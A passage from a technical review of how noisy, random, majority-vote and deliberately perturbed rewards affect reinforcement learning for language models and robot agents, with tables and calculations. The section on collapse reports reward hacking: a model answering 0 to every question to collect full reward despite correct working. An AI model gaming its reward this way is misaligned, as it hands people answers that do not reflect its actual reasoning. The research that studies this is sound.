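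They then tried to locate this route. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results, called activations, to the next. The researchers copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how often this produced the correct answer.

Copying worked well up to layer 20, then became much less effective at layer 21. It worked better for the parts of each layer that researchers associate with stored facts than for the parts that move information between words. A separate measurement suggested the parts associated with stored facts contributed most to the change around layers 21 and 22. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and later layers adapt to it. In a Llama model, copying had little effect at any layer.

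They also report that strengthening or weakening particular signals in these layers raised or lowered performance on contaminated tests. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that those signals affect the answers.

It is less certain whether the signals represent memory. For these tests, Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition also includes questions the model got right by writing code or using the right format. The comparison with Llama does not resolve this either, because spurious rewards had not improved Llama, so there was little improvement to transfer.

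Yan and colleagues used MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics questions, as a second contaminated test because the model's score on it had changed so much. But something other than contamination may have caused that change, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.37% of the questions exactly when Wu and colleagues gave it 60% of each one. Yan and colleagues attribute the small gain on LiveMathBench to better formatting and existing skills, because the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

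### Different models trained on identical responses

All of these explanations have to account for the differences between models, but a stronger model also writes different responses, and GRPO trains it on those responses. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They compared two checkpoints, or saved stages, of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of the main training on web text. The later one had also gone through mid-training on 5 billion tokens of a curated mixture with more task-focused data.

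Each checkpoint generated a set of responses. The researchers assigned the responses random rewards and trained both checkpoints on both sets, so the two learned from the same responses and rewards. They repeated each combination of checkpoint and response set 16 times with 500 updates.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
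| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from each set of responses, so response quality cannot be the whole explanation. Quality still contributed, since both checkpoints gained more on average from the later checkpoint's responses.

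The best results are not typical. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so even changes with no preferred direction may raise the average. This pattern fits a random walk that occasionally reaches a much better way of answering.

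#### Training on questions without content

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no correct answer to reward. They used a checkpoint from further into mid-training, which started at 20.5% on real problems. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

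The instruction prompted the model to write in the style of a worked solution, though it gave no answers. Random updates could then strengthen useful parts of that style, such as the required format for the final answer. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Mao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on checkpoints from earlier in OLMo-2's training. With the earliest checkpoints, even correct rewards improved accuracy only slightly on newly generated grade-school problems. With later ones, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. A checkpoint's initial accuracy was a poor guide to how much it could improve. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The researchers call what a model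 can attain under a given kind and amount of training its *reachability*.

These results seem to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards did not help OLMo. But Shao and colleagues used a different task, competition mathematics, on which OLMo2-7B started at 9.0%, and they did not look for the best of many runs.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All of these studies trace the gains to something the model acquired before reinforcement learning, and none claims that random rewards carry information about which answers are correct. The same reward can therefore help one model and harm another, so Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both recommend testing training methods on several model families. If a new reward raises Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 20 points, a random reward may have raised it just as much.

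Shao and colleagues found reliable gains only with clipping, while Chen and colleagues, using the same model and nearly the same settings, often saw gains without it and losses with it. Differences in software, prompts or random seeds might explain the conflict, especially since unclipped runs vary so much.

They also disagree about what the model draws on. Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues emphasize memorized answers, whereas Shao and colleagues emphasize habits such as writing code. Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems, so memorized test questions are not always necessary, but those gains came mainly from OLMo and may have a different cause from Qwen's. Qwen could be drawing on both memorized answers and habits. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and testing it on MATH-500 questions with new numbers could separate the two, because memorized answers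 would be wrong but better habits would still help.

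## Whether early training needs consistent rewards more than accurate ones

A reward can be wrong and still follow a clear pattern. In the last section, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it earned rewards for its own most common wrong answers. Such results suggest that a learner may need a consistent reward at first and an accurate one only later. "Consistent" can mean several things, though:

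- A *repeatable* reward gives the same behaviour the same score every time.
- A *self-agreeing* reward favours the answer that the learner already gives most often.
- A *stable* reward follows the same rule from the start of training to the end.

A checker that always rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" applies the same rule throughout training, regardless of what the learner usually answers. A majority vote rewards the learner's most common answer, so the rewarded answer can change as the learner changes.

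A direct test of the claim would give each learner the same number of wrong rewards, but vary whether the errors follow a pattern or are random and whether they occur early or late in training. None of the studies below ran this comparison, though several test part of the claim.

### Repeatable rewards

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated robot that had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way. On a quarter of the robot's steps, a trainer (a second program that had already learned the task) suggested the next action. Cruz and colleagues varied the probability that the suggestion was sensible, which they call the "consistency" of the trainer's feedback.

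With perfect advice, the learners earned much more reward than learners without a trainer, even when they followed only a quarter of the suggestions. Results were close to this when 95% of the suggestions were right. At 75%, the trainer didn't clearly help, and more frequent advice slightly reduced the reward. A learner that always obeys a trainer who is right 75% of the time takes a bad suggestion on about 6% of its steps, and one bad action, such as wiping where the cup stands, can end the attempt with a reward of −1.

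In this experiment, consistency is a form of accuracy, so the result cannot show which matters more. The advice was also about actions, while the rewards were always correct.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, come closer to separating consistency from accuracy. They took answers that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had given to 636 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning, and calculated the average update that accurate rewards would produce. Then they flipped some of the rewards and measured how much the direction of the update changed. They chose the flips either at random or by a rule that took the reward away from the longest correct answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones.

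In the table, 1 means that the update points in the same direction as with accurate rewards, 0 that the two directions are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The length rule's errors are more consistent than random flips, because it treats long correct answers the same way on every question, but they do far more damage. Its bias towards short answers adds up over many questions, whereas random flips favour no particular kind of answer and so largely cancel out.

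The opposite can be true among answers to the same question, where flipping a whole group's rewards does less harm than flipping individual ones. Wilson and colleagues' comparison also concerns the direction of the first update, so it does not show how well a model would perform after long training with either kind of error.

### Rewards that agree with the learner's usual answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models without reference answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model write 64 responses to each question and treats the most common final answer, the *pseudo-label*, as correct. Responses that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses. Because the method never uses reference answers, the model can be trained on the test questions themselves.

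With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Qwen models may have memorized some of these questions, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%. On GPQA, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points. A smaller Qwen model gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but only 16.8 on the hardest.

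#### Why 92% of the rewards were correct

When training on AIME 2024 began, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that this happened because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer, which was used as the pseudo-label, made up only 16.6% of all responses, so most wrong answers didn't match it and correctly received no reward, even when the pseudo-label was also wrong.

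A high share of correct rewards can still teach the wrong answer. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem whose correct answer is 25. Two of them are 30, one is 25, and the other thirteen are all different wrong numbers. The vote makes 30 the pseudo-label:

| Answers | Number | Reward from the vote | True reward | Advantage from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.38 |
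| Other wrong numbers | 13 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |

Thirteen of the 16 rewards (81%) are correct. But the vote rewards 2 of the 15 wrong answers and does not reward the correct one, so $J$ is −0.13. Training therefore makes the wrong answer, 30, more likely and the correct answer, 25, less likely.

The share of correct rewards is a poor measure here because a verifier can score well by rejecting nearly everything. If only one of 16 answers were correct, a verifier that rejected them all would be right 15 times and teach the model nothing. On AIME 2024, where the untrained model was right 12.9% of the time, a verifier that rejected every answer would be right about 87% of the time.

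The vote did better than that. Combining the published averages suggests that about 83% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones received a reward, which puts $J$ near 0.8 over all the questions together. This is a rough estimate because the averages come from slightly different sampling settings. Most of the correct answers were to questions where the vote was right. On the 63% of questions where the vote was wrong, no correct answer received a reward, so $J$ was negative for every such question that the model had answered correctly at least once.

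#### How other questions can outweigh a wrong vote

The method works even on questions where the vote is wrong. According to Wilson and colleagues, this is because all the questions in a batch update the same network. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own answers account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes tend to produce errors specific to each question, which cancel out, whereas correct votes reinforce ways of reasoning that many questions share.

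In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of 256 questions. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update from the whole batch would still make the model more accurate on 82% of those questions. They also tested the model on 66 difficult problems from outside the training set on which its majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce.

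Votes were still not a full substitute for accurate rewards. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the accuracy of single answers to MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for accurate rewards. But it had raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. The model had mostly learned from the votes to give its usual answer more reliably.

#### How a question settles on one answer

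If training returns to the same questions many times, the vote can also entrench a wrong answer. An answer that wins the vote becomes more likely, which helps it win the next one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealized setting, this reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated which answer wins when two start out nearly equal. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the model's internal scores for the two answers, $\eta$ the size of each training step, and $\bar\sigma$ a constant that measures the randomness of the votes. If the scores of different answers change independently and the steps are small, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

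$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $x$. If the two answers start level, each wins half the time. A larger initial gap helps the leader, while larger steps help the runner-up, because a few lucky votes then move the scores further. In one of Hwang and colleagues' simulations, with groups of eight answers, the runner-up won 30% of the time. In a real network the scores do not change independently, since training on less common answers also shifts the two leaders, and a fuller version of the formula allows for this.

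They tested their predictions on multiple-choice questions with three language models. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 decided questions. Early mistakes are therefore especially harmful with this kind of reward, because a few unlucky votes at the start can determine what the model answers from then on.

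More votes per question help only when the correct answer is the model's most likely one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes wrong votes caused by an unrepresentative sample from those that reflect the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time, with its other answers scattered. The wrong answer then beats the correct one in roughly 32% of votes with 16 answers and 17% of votes with 64. If the two probabilities are swapped, a larger vote picks the wrong answer more often.

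Hwang and colleagues' results are compatible with the repairs that Wilson and colleagues observed. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps on a large, varied set of questions, and they expect votes to fail when a model sees the same questions so often that its errors accumulate.

#### Collapse onto the same answer for every question

Longer training can make a model give the same answer to unrelated questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes this in Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. At step 846, the model answered 0 to both a question about the mass of sugar in a solution and one about the top speed of a wheel. Its working for the first reached the correct mass, 68.4 grams, and its working for the second also contained the correct result. All the responses in each group agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward.

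In majority-vote training, a model can earn reward on every question by always answering 0, a shortcut that, like a trigger word, works whatever the question is. Once all the responses agree, the vote no longer pushes the model to change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this outcome is inevitable in an idealized model of such training, because the questions share one network and making an answer more likely on one question also makes it more likely on others.

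The number of training problems seems to matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training without labels was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In its own experiments, removing a direction of change that the problems shared prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. Learning from some problems can therefore correct a model's answers to others, but it can also spread a bad answer.

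Early signs can appear much sooner than step 846. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. But step counts are hard to compare across experiments because the number of responses per step varies.

#### An audit of the votes

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, checked the rewards from majority votes against the correct answers throughout training. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, 94.7% of the rewards were correct in the first 15 of 90 updates and 94.2% in the last 15. The votes did not become more accurate as the model improved. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were false positives.

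They also developed a remedy. A second language model, which they call a *rectifier*, learns to judge solutions from a small set of questions with known answers. During training on other questions, it checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one, and if it can't confirm either, no response earns a reward. The counts that Shen and colleagues published for Llama-3.1-8B make it possible to calculate $J$:

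| Questions | Reward | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Majority vote | 98.5% | 57.8% | 0.41 |
| MATH-500 | With rectifier | 96.9% | 5.4% | 0.92 |
| AMC23 | Majority vote | 98.6% | 64.8% | 0.34 |
| AMC23 | With rectifier | 83.7% | 5.4% | 0.78 |

These errors were concentrated on questions where the model's usual answer was wrong, so the vote rewarded that answer instead of the correct one. Random errors with the same $J$ of 0.41 would only have slowed training. After training with votes, at least one of Llama's 32 attempts was right on 67.0% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 91.6% after training with true rewards. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the figures were 50.0% and 95.0%.

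Shen and colleagues tested nine combinations of model, rectifier and question set, and the rectifier improved the accuracy of single answers in all of them. They ran most combinations only once. In the one combination they repeated with three random seeds, Qwen3-1.7B on AMC23, average accuracy was 55.4% with votes, 60.0% with the rectifier and 64.7% with true rewards. The more accurate reward helped even though it matched the model's usual answer less often.

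### Rewards that follow a stable rule

A reward can also change because the system that issues it is still learning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their tasks, a policy moves a small window over a cluttered image, and a classifier tries to recognize a digit from what the window reveals. The policy's reward depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct digit.

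Early in training, the classifier that supplies the rewards is poor, so it can give a low reward even when the window has revealed the digit clearly. A poor policy also shows the classifier few useful parts of the image, so each slows the other's learning. When Li and colleagues used rewards from a fully trained classifier instead, the policy learned faster and became more accurate.

That classifier was stable, but it was also much more accurate than one that was still learning, so the experiment doesn't show which property helped. Li and colleagues propose letting the classifier keep changing while reducing the effect of its mistakes. The usual reward is based on the logarithm of the probability, which magnifies errors at low probabilities. If the classifier gives the correct digit 1% when it should give 2%, the logarithm is off by 0.69, compared with 0.02 if it gives 50% instead of 51%.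 Li and colleagues use a reward that rises in proportion to the probability, with a limit on its range, and report faster and more stable learning in several tasks.

Wilson and colleagues found evidence that stability has little value on its own. They compared votes by the current model with fixed labels from votes by the untrained model. The fixed labels were nearly as accurate, but they produced far less of the update that accurate rewards would give. Egashira and colleagues' policies often benefited from occasional use of an exact verifier, even though this kept changing the reward rule.

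Early errors might still matter more than later ones if what a learner learns first is hard to change. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found that agents can rely too much on their earliest experiences and learn less from later ones, and that periodically resetting part of the agent's network helps. They studied overfitting to early data, which can occur even if every reward is correct. Their agents also store past experiences and train on them repeatedly, whereas GRPO uses each batch for only a few updates, so the effect may be weaker in language models.

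### Less accurate rewards that speed up early learning

A less accurate reward can be better at first for reasons unrelated to consistency. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and receives one reward at the end. A strict rule rewards the learner only if every decision is right, while a looser one accepts a few mistakes.

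The table compares two learners that each make ten decisions under a loose rule, which requires at least eight to be right. The beginner is right half the time and the skilled learner 95% of the time.

| Learner | Rule | Episodes rewarded | Average correct decisions, all episodes | Average correct decisions, rewarded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Strict | 0.1% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginner | Loose | 5.5% | 5.0 | 8.2 |
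| Skilled | Strict | 59.9% | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Skilled | Loose | 98.8% | 9.5 | 9.53 |

Under the strict rule, the beginner gets a reward about once in 1,000 episodes, so it learns very little. The loose rule rewards it 56 times as often. Nearly all of those rewarded episodes contain a mistake, but they are still much better than average. For the skilled learner, the loose rule rewards almost every episode, and the rewarded episodes are hardly better than the rest.

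With a constant step size, Patel and colleagues' formula implies that accuracy in this example initially rises 36 times as fast under the loose rule as under the strict one. Later, the error shrinks far more slowly under the loose rule. In a version of the model that keeps the learner's weights at a fixed size, the error levels off under both rules. The remaining error grows with the square root of the step size under the strict rule and with the fourth root under the loose one, so it is larger under the loose rule when steps are small.

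Both rules are repeatable and stable, so this trade-off is between accuracy and how often the learner receives a useful reward early in training. The model is very simple, with a single-layer learner that updates only after a reward.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) argues that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if it gives similar scores to all the responses the policy currently produces. Suppose a policy chooses equally often among three responses with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.8, which puts the second-best response first.

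With an ordinary policy-gradient update, the second model initially raises the true reward 40 times as fast because its scores differ much more. But if training continues, the policy settles on the second-best response, while the first model would eventually lead it to the best one. GRPO's rescaling reduces the slowdown from small score differences unless all the scores are equal. A reward model's usefulness for training therefore depends on the policy as well as on the model's accuracy, since another policy might produce responses to which the first model gives clearly different scores.

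### The narrower claim that survives

Early training can tolerate many wrong rewards as long as correct answers still earn more on average than the model's wrong answers, and the errors do not favour the same kind of response on every question. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the training questions was practically the same with vote-based rewards as with accurate ones for the first 15 steps. In Shen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy after 15 updates was 58.5% with vote-based rewards and 58.6% with true rewards. The gap was 0.6 points after 30 updates and about 1.3 after 90.

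Both comparisons used models whose majority answer was usually right from the start, so the votes were fairly accurate as well as consistent with the model's usual answer. Neither comparison therefore shows that this consistency can make up for inaccuracy. When the majority answer is often wrong, accuracy matters most in the early votes, because later training may not undo their effects.

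## Noise, scaling and sign flipping added to rewards on purpose

Reward errors are usually accidents, but some researchers add them deliberately. In *reward augmentation*, a developer who has a correct reward changes it during training, hoping the learner will end up with a higher true reward.

One reason to add noise to rewards is to encourage exploration. A robot that earns points for moving forward may learn to shuffle and never try running. Noise in the reward could push it out of this habit. Another reason is to reduce overfitting, in which a learner relies on accidental features of its training experience. Developers of image-recognition programs counter this by training on cropped and recoloured copies of pictures, and noisy rewards might have a similar effect.

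### Zero-mean noise as a way to explore

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add a random number to every reward. The numbers come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so they cancel out over many steps. The standard deviation shrinks steadily during training:

$$\sigma(t)=\sigma_{\max}-(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the number of steps over which the noise fades. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero, the learner finishes with the original reward.

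The idea comes from methods that give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Early in training, these bonuses are close to random because nearly every state is unfamiliar and the networks that estimate novelty are untrained. Ma and colleagues therefore replace them with plain noise, which takes almost no computation. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had already proposed random bonuses at scattered steps for similar reasons.

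Noise should help most when rewards are rare. In a maze where only one corner has a reward, a learner that has never reached the corner estimates that every move is worth zero and may repeat the same few moves. Noise makes its estimates differ, so its preferred moves keep changing.

Ma and colleagues prove that one training step on noisy targets makes a network's outputs more varied, by an amount that grows with the square of the noise and the square of the step size. They conclude from this that the learner visits a wider range of states, which is less certain. A learner that picks actions by their estimated values becomes more decisive when those estimates are further apart, so noise can also make its behaviour less varied between one update and the next. Even if the learner does visit more states, this helps only if some of them are useful.

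They report that the noise improved PPO and SAC, an algorithm that stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, on several simulated robot tasks with both rare and frequent rewards.

### Three kinds of reward noise on five robot tasks

Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much broader comparison. They wrote *wrappers*, small programs that sit between a task and the learner and alter what the learner receives. Three of them alter rewards:

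| Wrapper | Change to the reward | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | adds a normally distributed number with a mean of zero | standard deviation of 0.001 or 1 |
| Uniform noise | adds a number drawn evenly from a range | −0.001 to 0.001 |
| Random scaling | multiplies the reward by a random factor | 0.8 to 1.2, or 0.5 to 1.5 |

Other wrappers disturbed the robot's observations or ended episodes early. The *noise rate* was the probability that a wrapper acted on a given step, or on a given episode for early endings. Khraishi and Okhrati tried six rates from 1% to 100%, which gave 90 settings, 30 of them for reward noise.

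They tested every setting with PPO, SAC and TD3, another algorithm that reuses stored experience. The tasks were the half-cheetah, the hopper, the walker, a humanoid and an arm that pushes an object. Each run lasted a million steps, and they measured the result in a separate test without noise. They used ten random seeds for PPO and five for the other two.

The largest gain came from PPO on the walker. Scaling 5% of the rewards by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 raised the average score by 90%, from 1,806 to 3,425. But the scores varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 1,207 without noise and 1,481 with it. The gain of 1,619 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. That would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had chosen this setting in advance, but it was the setting with the largest gain out of 90.

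The full results let readers check how much the choice mattered. The table compares PPO's score without noise to its scores under the 30 reward-noise settings.

| Task | No noise | Average of 30 settings | Best of 30 settings | Settings that beat no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,686 | 1,753 | 2,294 | 19 |
| Hopper | 1,470 | 1,170 | 1,878 | 7 |
| Humanoid | 754 | 666 | 779 | 2 |
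| Pusher | −58 | −55 | −47 | at least 21 |
| Walker | 1,806 | 2,453 | 3,425 | 28 |

The best setting beats the noise-free score on every task, even on the hopper and the humanoid, where reward noise usually lowered the score.

On the walker, the 30 averages have a standard deviation of about 430 points. If all 30 settings were equally good, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 460, given ten seeds per setting and the reported variation between seeds. The best of the 30 would then score about 3,400 by luck, almost exactly the published result. The scores at neighbouring noise rates also suggest that luck explains the result. With the same scaling range, the score was 2,622 at a rate of 1%, 3,425 at 5%, 2,702 at 10% and 1,855 at 20%.

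That still leaves an average gain of about 650 points on the walker. The noise may really have helped, but the noise-free score also comes from only ten runs and has a standard error of about 380, so slightly unlucky runs could explain the gap.

The tiny size of some of the noise that seemed to help also suggests luck. Without noise, the walker earned at least 1.8 points per step on average, yet changing a fifth of its rewards by at most 0.001 raised its score to 3,106. Noise in the observations with a standard deviation of 0.001 gave an average score of 2,490 over its six rates. Such small changes are unlikely to widen exploration much, but they can alter the course of a training run, much as a new random seed would.

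SAC's results on the half-cheetah follow the same pattern. The best setting raised the score from 9,515 to 11,772 and greatly reduced the variation between seeds. But nearly every reward-noise setting beat the noise-free score, including one that changed 1% of rewards by at most 0.001. For TD3, the best setting on each of the five tasks added noise to observations, not rewards.

A setting that helps on many tasks would be more convincing than a large gain on one. With SAC, three of the 90 settings improved the score on all five tasks. One of the three was normal reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 at a rate of 5%. TD3 had two such settings and PPO had none. If noise made no difference and each setting had an even chance of beating the noise-free score on each task, about three of the 90 would beat it on all five. This is only a rough guide because all the settings are compared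 with the same noise-free runs.

Khraishi and Okhrati describe their results as initial evidence and acknowledge the statistical uncertainty. They also found that some settings did harm. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward on half of all steps lowered PPO's score on all five tasks, by 15% on average.

### Adding a constant

A constant added to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if episodes cannot end early, but it can still change how a learner explores. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, explain why for algorithms that estimate the value of each action. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, adding $b$ to every reward raises every true value by

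$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The network that estimates these values normally starts near zero, whatever constant is added to the rewards. Adding a constant therefore has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting the estimates lower or higher.

For example, suppose moving left is worth 2, moving right is worth 3, and $\gamma=0.9$. The learner starts with estimates of zero, happens to try left first, and learns its value.

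| Constant added | True values of left and right | Estimates after learning left | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 0 | left |
| +1 | 12 and 13 | 12 and 0 | left |
| −1 | −8 and −7 | −8 and 0 | right |

With the negative constant, every action the learner tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried ones and discovers that right is better. A positive constant makes it keep choosing actions it has already tried. The effect is less clear-cut in practice, because a network that learns about one action usually changes its estimates for others too.

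Sun and colleagues tested this in a maze with a single reward in the far corner. The learner found the reward faster with a negative constant added than with a bonus for rarely visited states. The learner gets the bonus only after visiting a state, whereas a negative constant makes states look attractive before the learner visits them. But if reaching the corner ends the episode, a negative constant also gives the learner an incentive to get there quickly, so exploration may not explain the whole effect.

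They also report that adding positive constants to rewards improved offline learners, which need to avoid actions missing from their data. For online learners, they combined several value estimates trained with different constants. They left out multiplying rewards by a constant because it has much the same effect as changing the step size.

#### Constants at random steps

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, added a fixed number to the reward at random steps. Their simulated arm had to slide a puck to a target, losing 1 point per step until it succeeded. The more often they subtracted an extra point, the more often the arm succeeded. Subtracting 5 points on about half the steps gave the best result, but doing so more often made the result worse. Adding 1 point on more than half the steps nearly stopped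 learning.

This fits the explanation by Sun and colleagues, but the training method suggests another one. The learner also trained on failed attempts, relabelled as if the puck's final position had been the target. About 80% of the training data had such invented successes, and their reward stayed at 0. Subtracting points from the other rewards widened the gap between them and these successes. Adding a point at every step would have given ordinary failures a reward of 0 as well, making them indistinguishable from the invented successes. Vargas and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

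#### A constant that stopped language models from learning

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small Llama and Qwen models on a single mathematics problem, with one response per step and no baseline. When a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, the models learned to solve the problem every time and also improved on other problems. With 1 subtracted from each reward, so that a correct answer earned 0 and a wrong one −1, the models failed to learn the problem, and their scores on other problems kept falling.

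Subtracting 1 from every reward works like a constant baseline, so the average update stays the same, but individual updates differ greatly. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, it changes only after a correct answer, which becomes more likely. With rewards of 0 and −1, it changes only after a wrong answer, which happens 90% of the time. Each wrong answer becomes less likely, and its lost probability spreads over every other possible response, including nonsense.

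A negative constant thus pushes both kinds of learner to try other actions. This is useful in a maze with four possible moves, but it is less likely to help a language model, because almost all of the alternatives are wrong. Ordinary GRPO removes the constant, so the result does not carry over to it.

### Flipping signs at random

*Sign flipping* multiplies a reward by −1. Suppose a developer flips each reward $r$ independently with probability $p$ and does not tell the learner which ones. The resulting reward $r'$ has the following mean and variance:

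$$\mathbb{E}[r']=(1-2p)\,r,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(r')=4p(1-p)\,r^2$$

If the sign of a reward $r$ flips with probability $p=0.2$, the average reward is $0.6r$ and the variance is $0.64r^2$, so the standard deviation is $0.8r$. For example, an action worth 10 points earns 10 about 80% of the time and −10 about 20% of the time, for an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 8.

As with other random errors, sign flips at a rate below 50% leave the averages in the correct order, but the learner needs more samples to detect that order. If one action is worth 10 and another 8, one try of each would normally show which is better. With $p=0.2$, the averages are 6 and 4.8, and the learner needs about 290 tries of each before the difference is twice its standard error.

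Adding a constant to every reward, which would otherwise be harmless, can make flipped rewards almost useless. If the two actions are worth 110 and 108, the averages still differ by 1.2, but the noise has grown with the rewards, and the learner needs to try each action about 42,000 times.

How much an episode's total reward varies also depends on how often the developer decides whether to flip. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, and the chance of a flip is 20%. If each step's reward flips separately, most of the noise cancels out within the episode, and the total averages 600 with a standard deviation of about 25. If all the rewards in an episode flip together, the total is either 1,000 or −1,000, with a standard deviation of 800.

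For a language model, the effect of sign flipping depends on how the verifier scores wrong answers. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, sign flipping is the same as flipping the verifier's verdicts at random, with $J=0.6$ at $p=0.2$. If wrong answers score 0, flipping leaves them unchanged and only changes the rewards of correct answers, from 1 to −1. In a GRPO group of eight with two correct answers, flipping the reward of one gives it an advantage of −2, while the other correct answer gets +2 and the six wrong answers get 0. Training then makes the flipped correct answer less likely and has no direct effect on the wrong ones.

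#### Sign flips compared with other noise

For exploration, random sign flips have clear disadvantages compared with zero-mean noise. They shrink the average reward, and dividing by $1-2p$ to restore it also increases the noise. At $p=0.2$, the standard deviation rises to 133% of the reward, compared with about 2.6% for the scaling noise that produced the 90% gain on the walker.

Sign flips also don't help exploration where it is hardest. In a maze with a single reward in one corner, the learner receives zero everywhere else, and flipping zero leaves it at zero, so the learner gets no push towards new moves. When it does reach the corner, the flip turns the reward into a penalty one time in five.

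### Flips that are not errors

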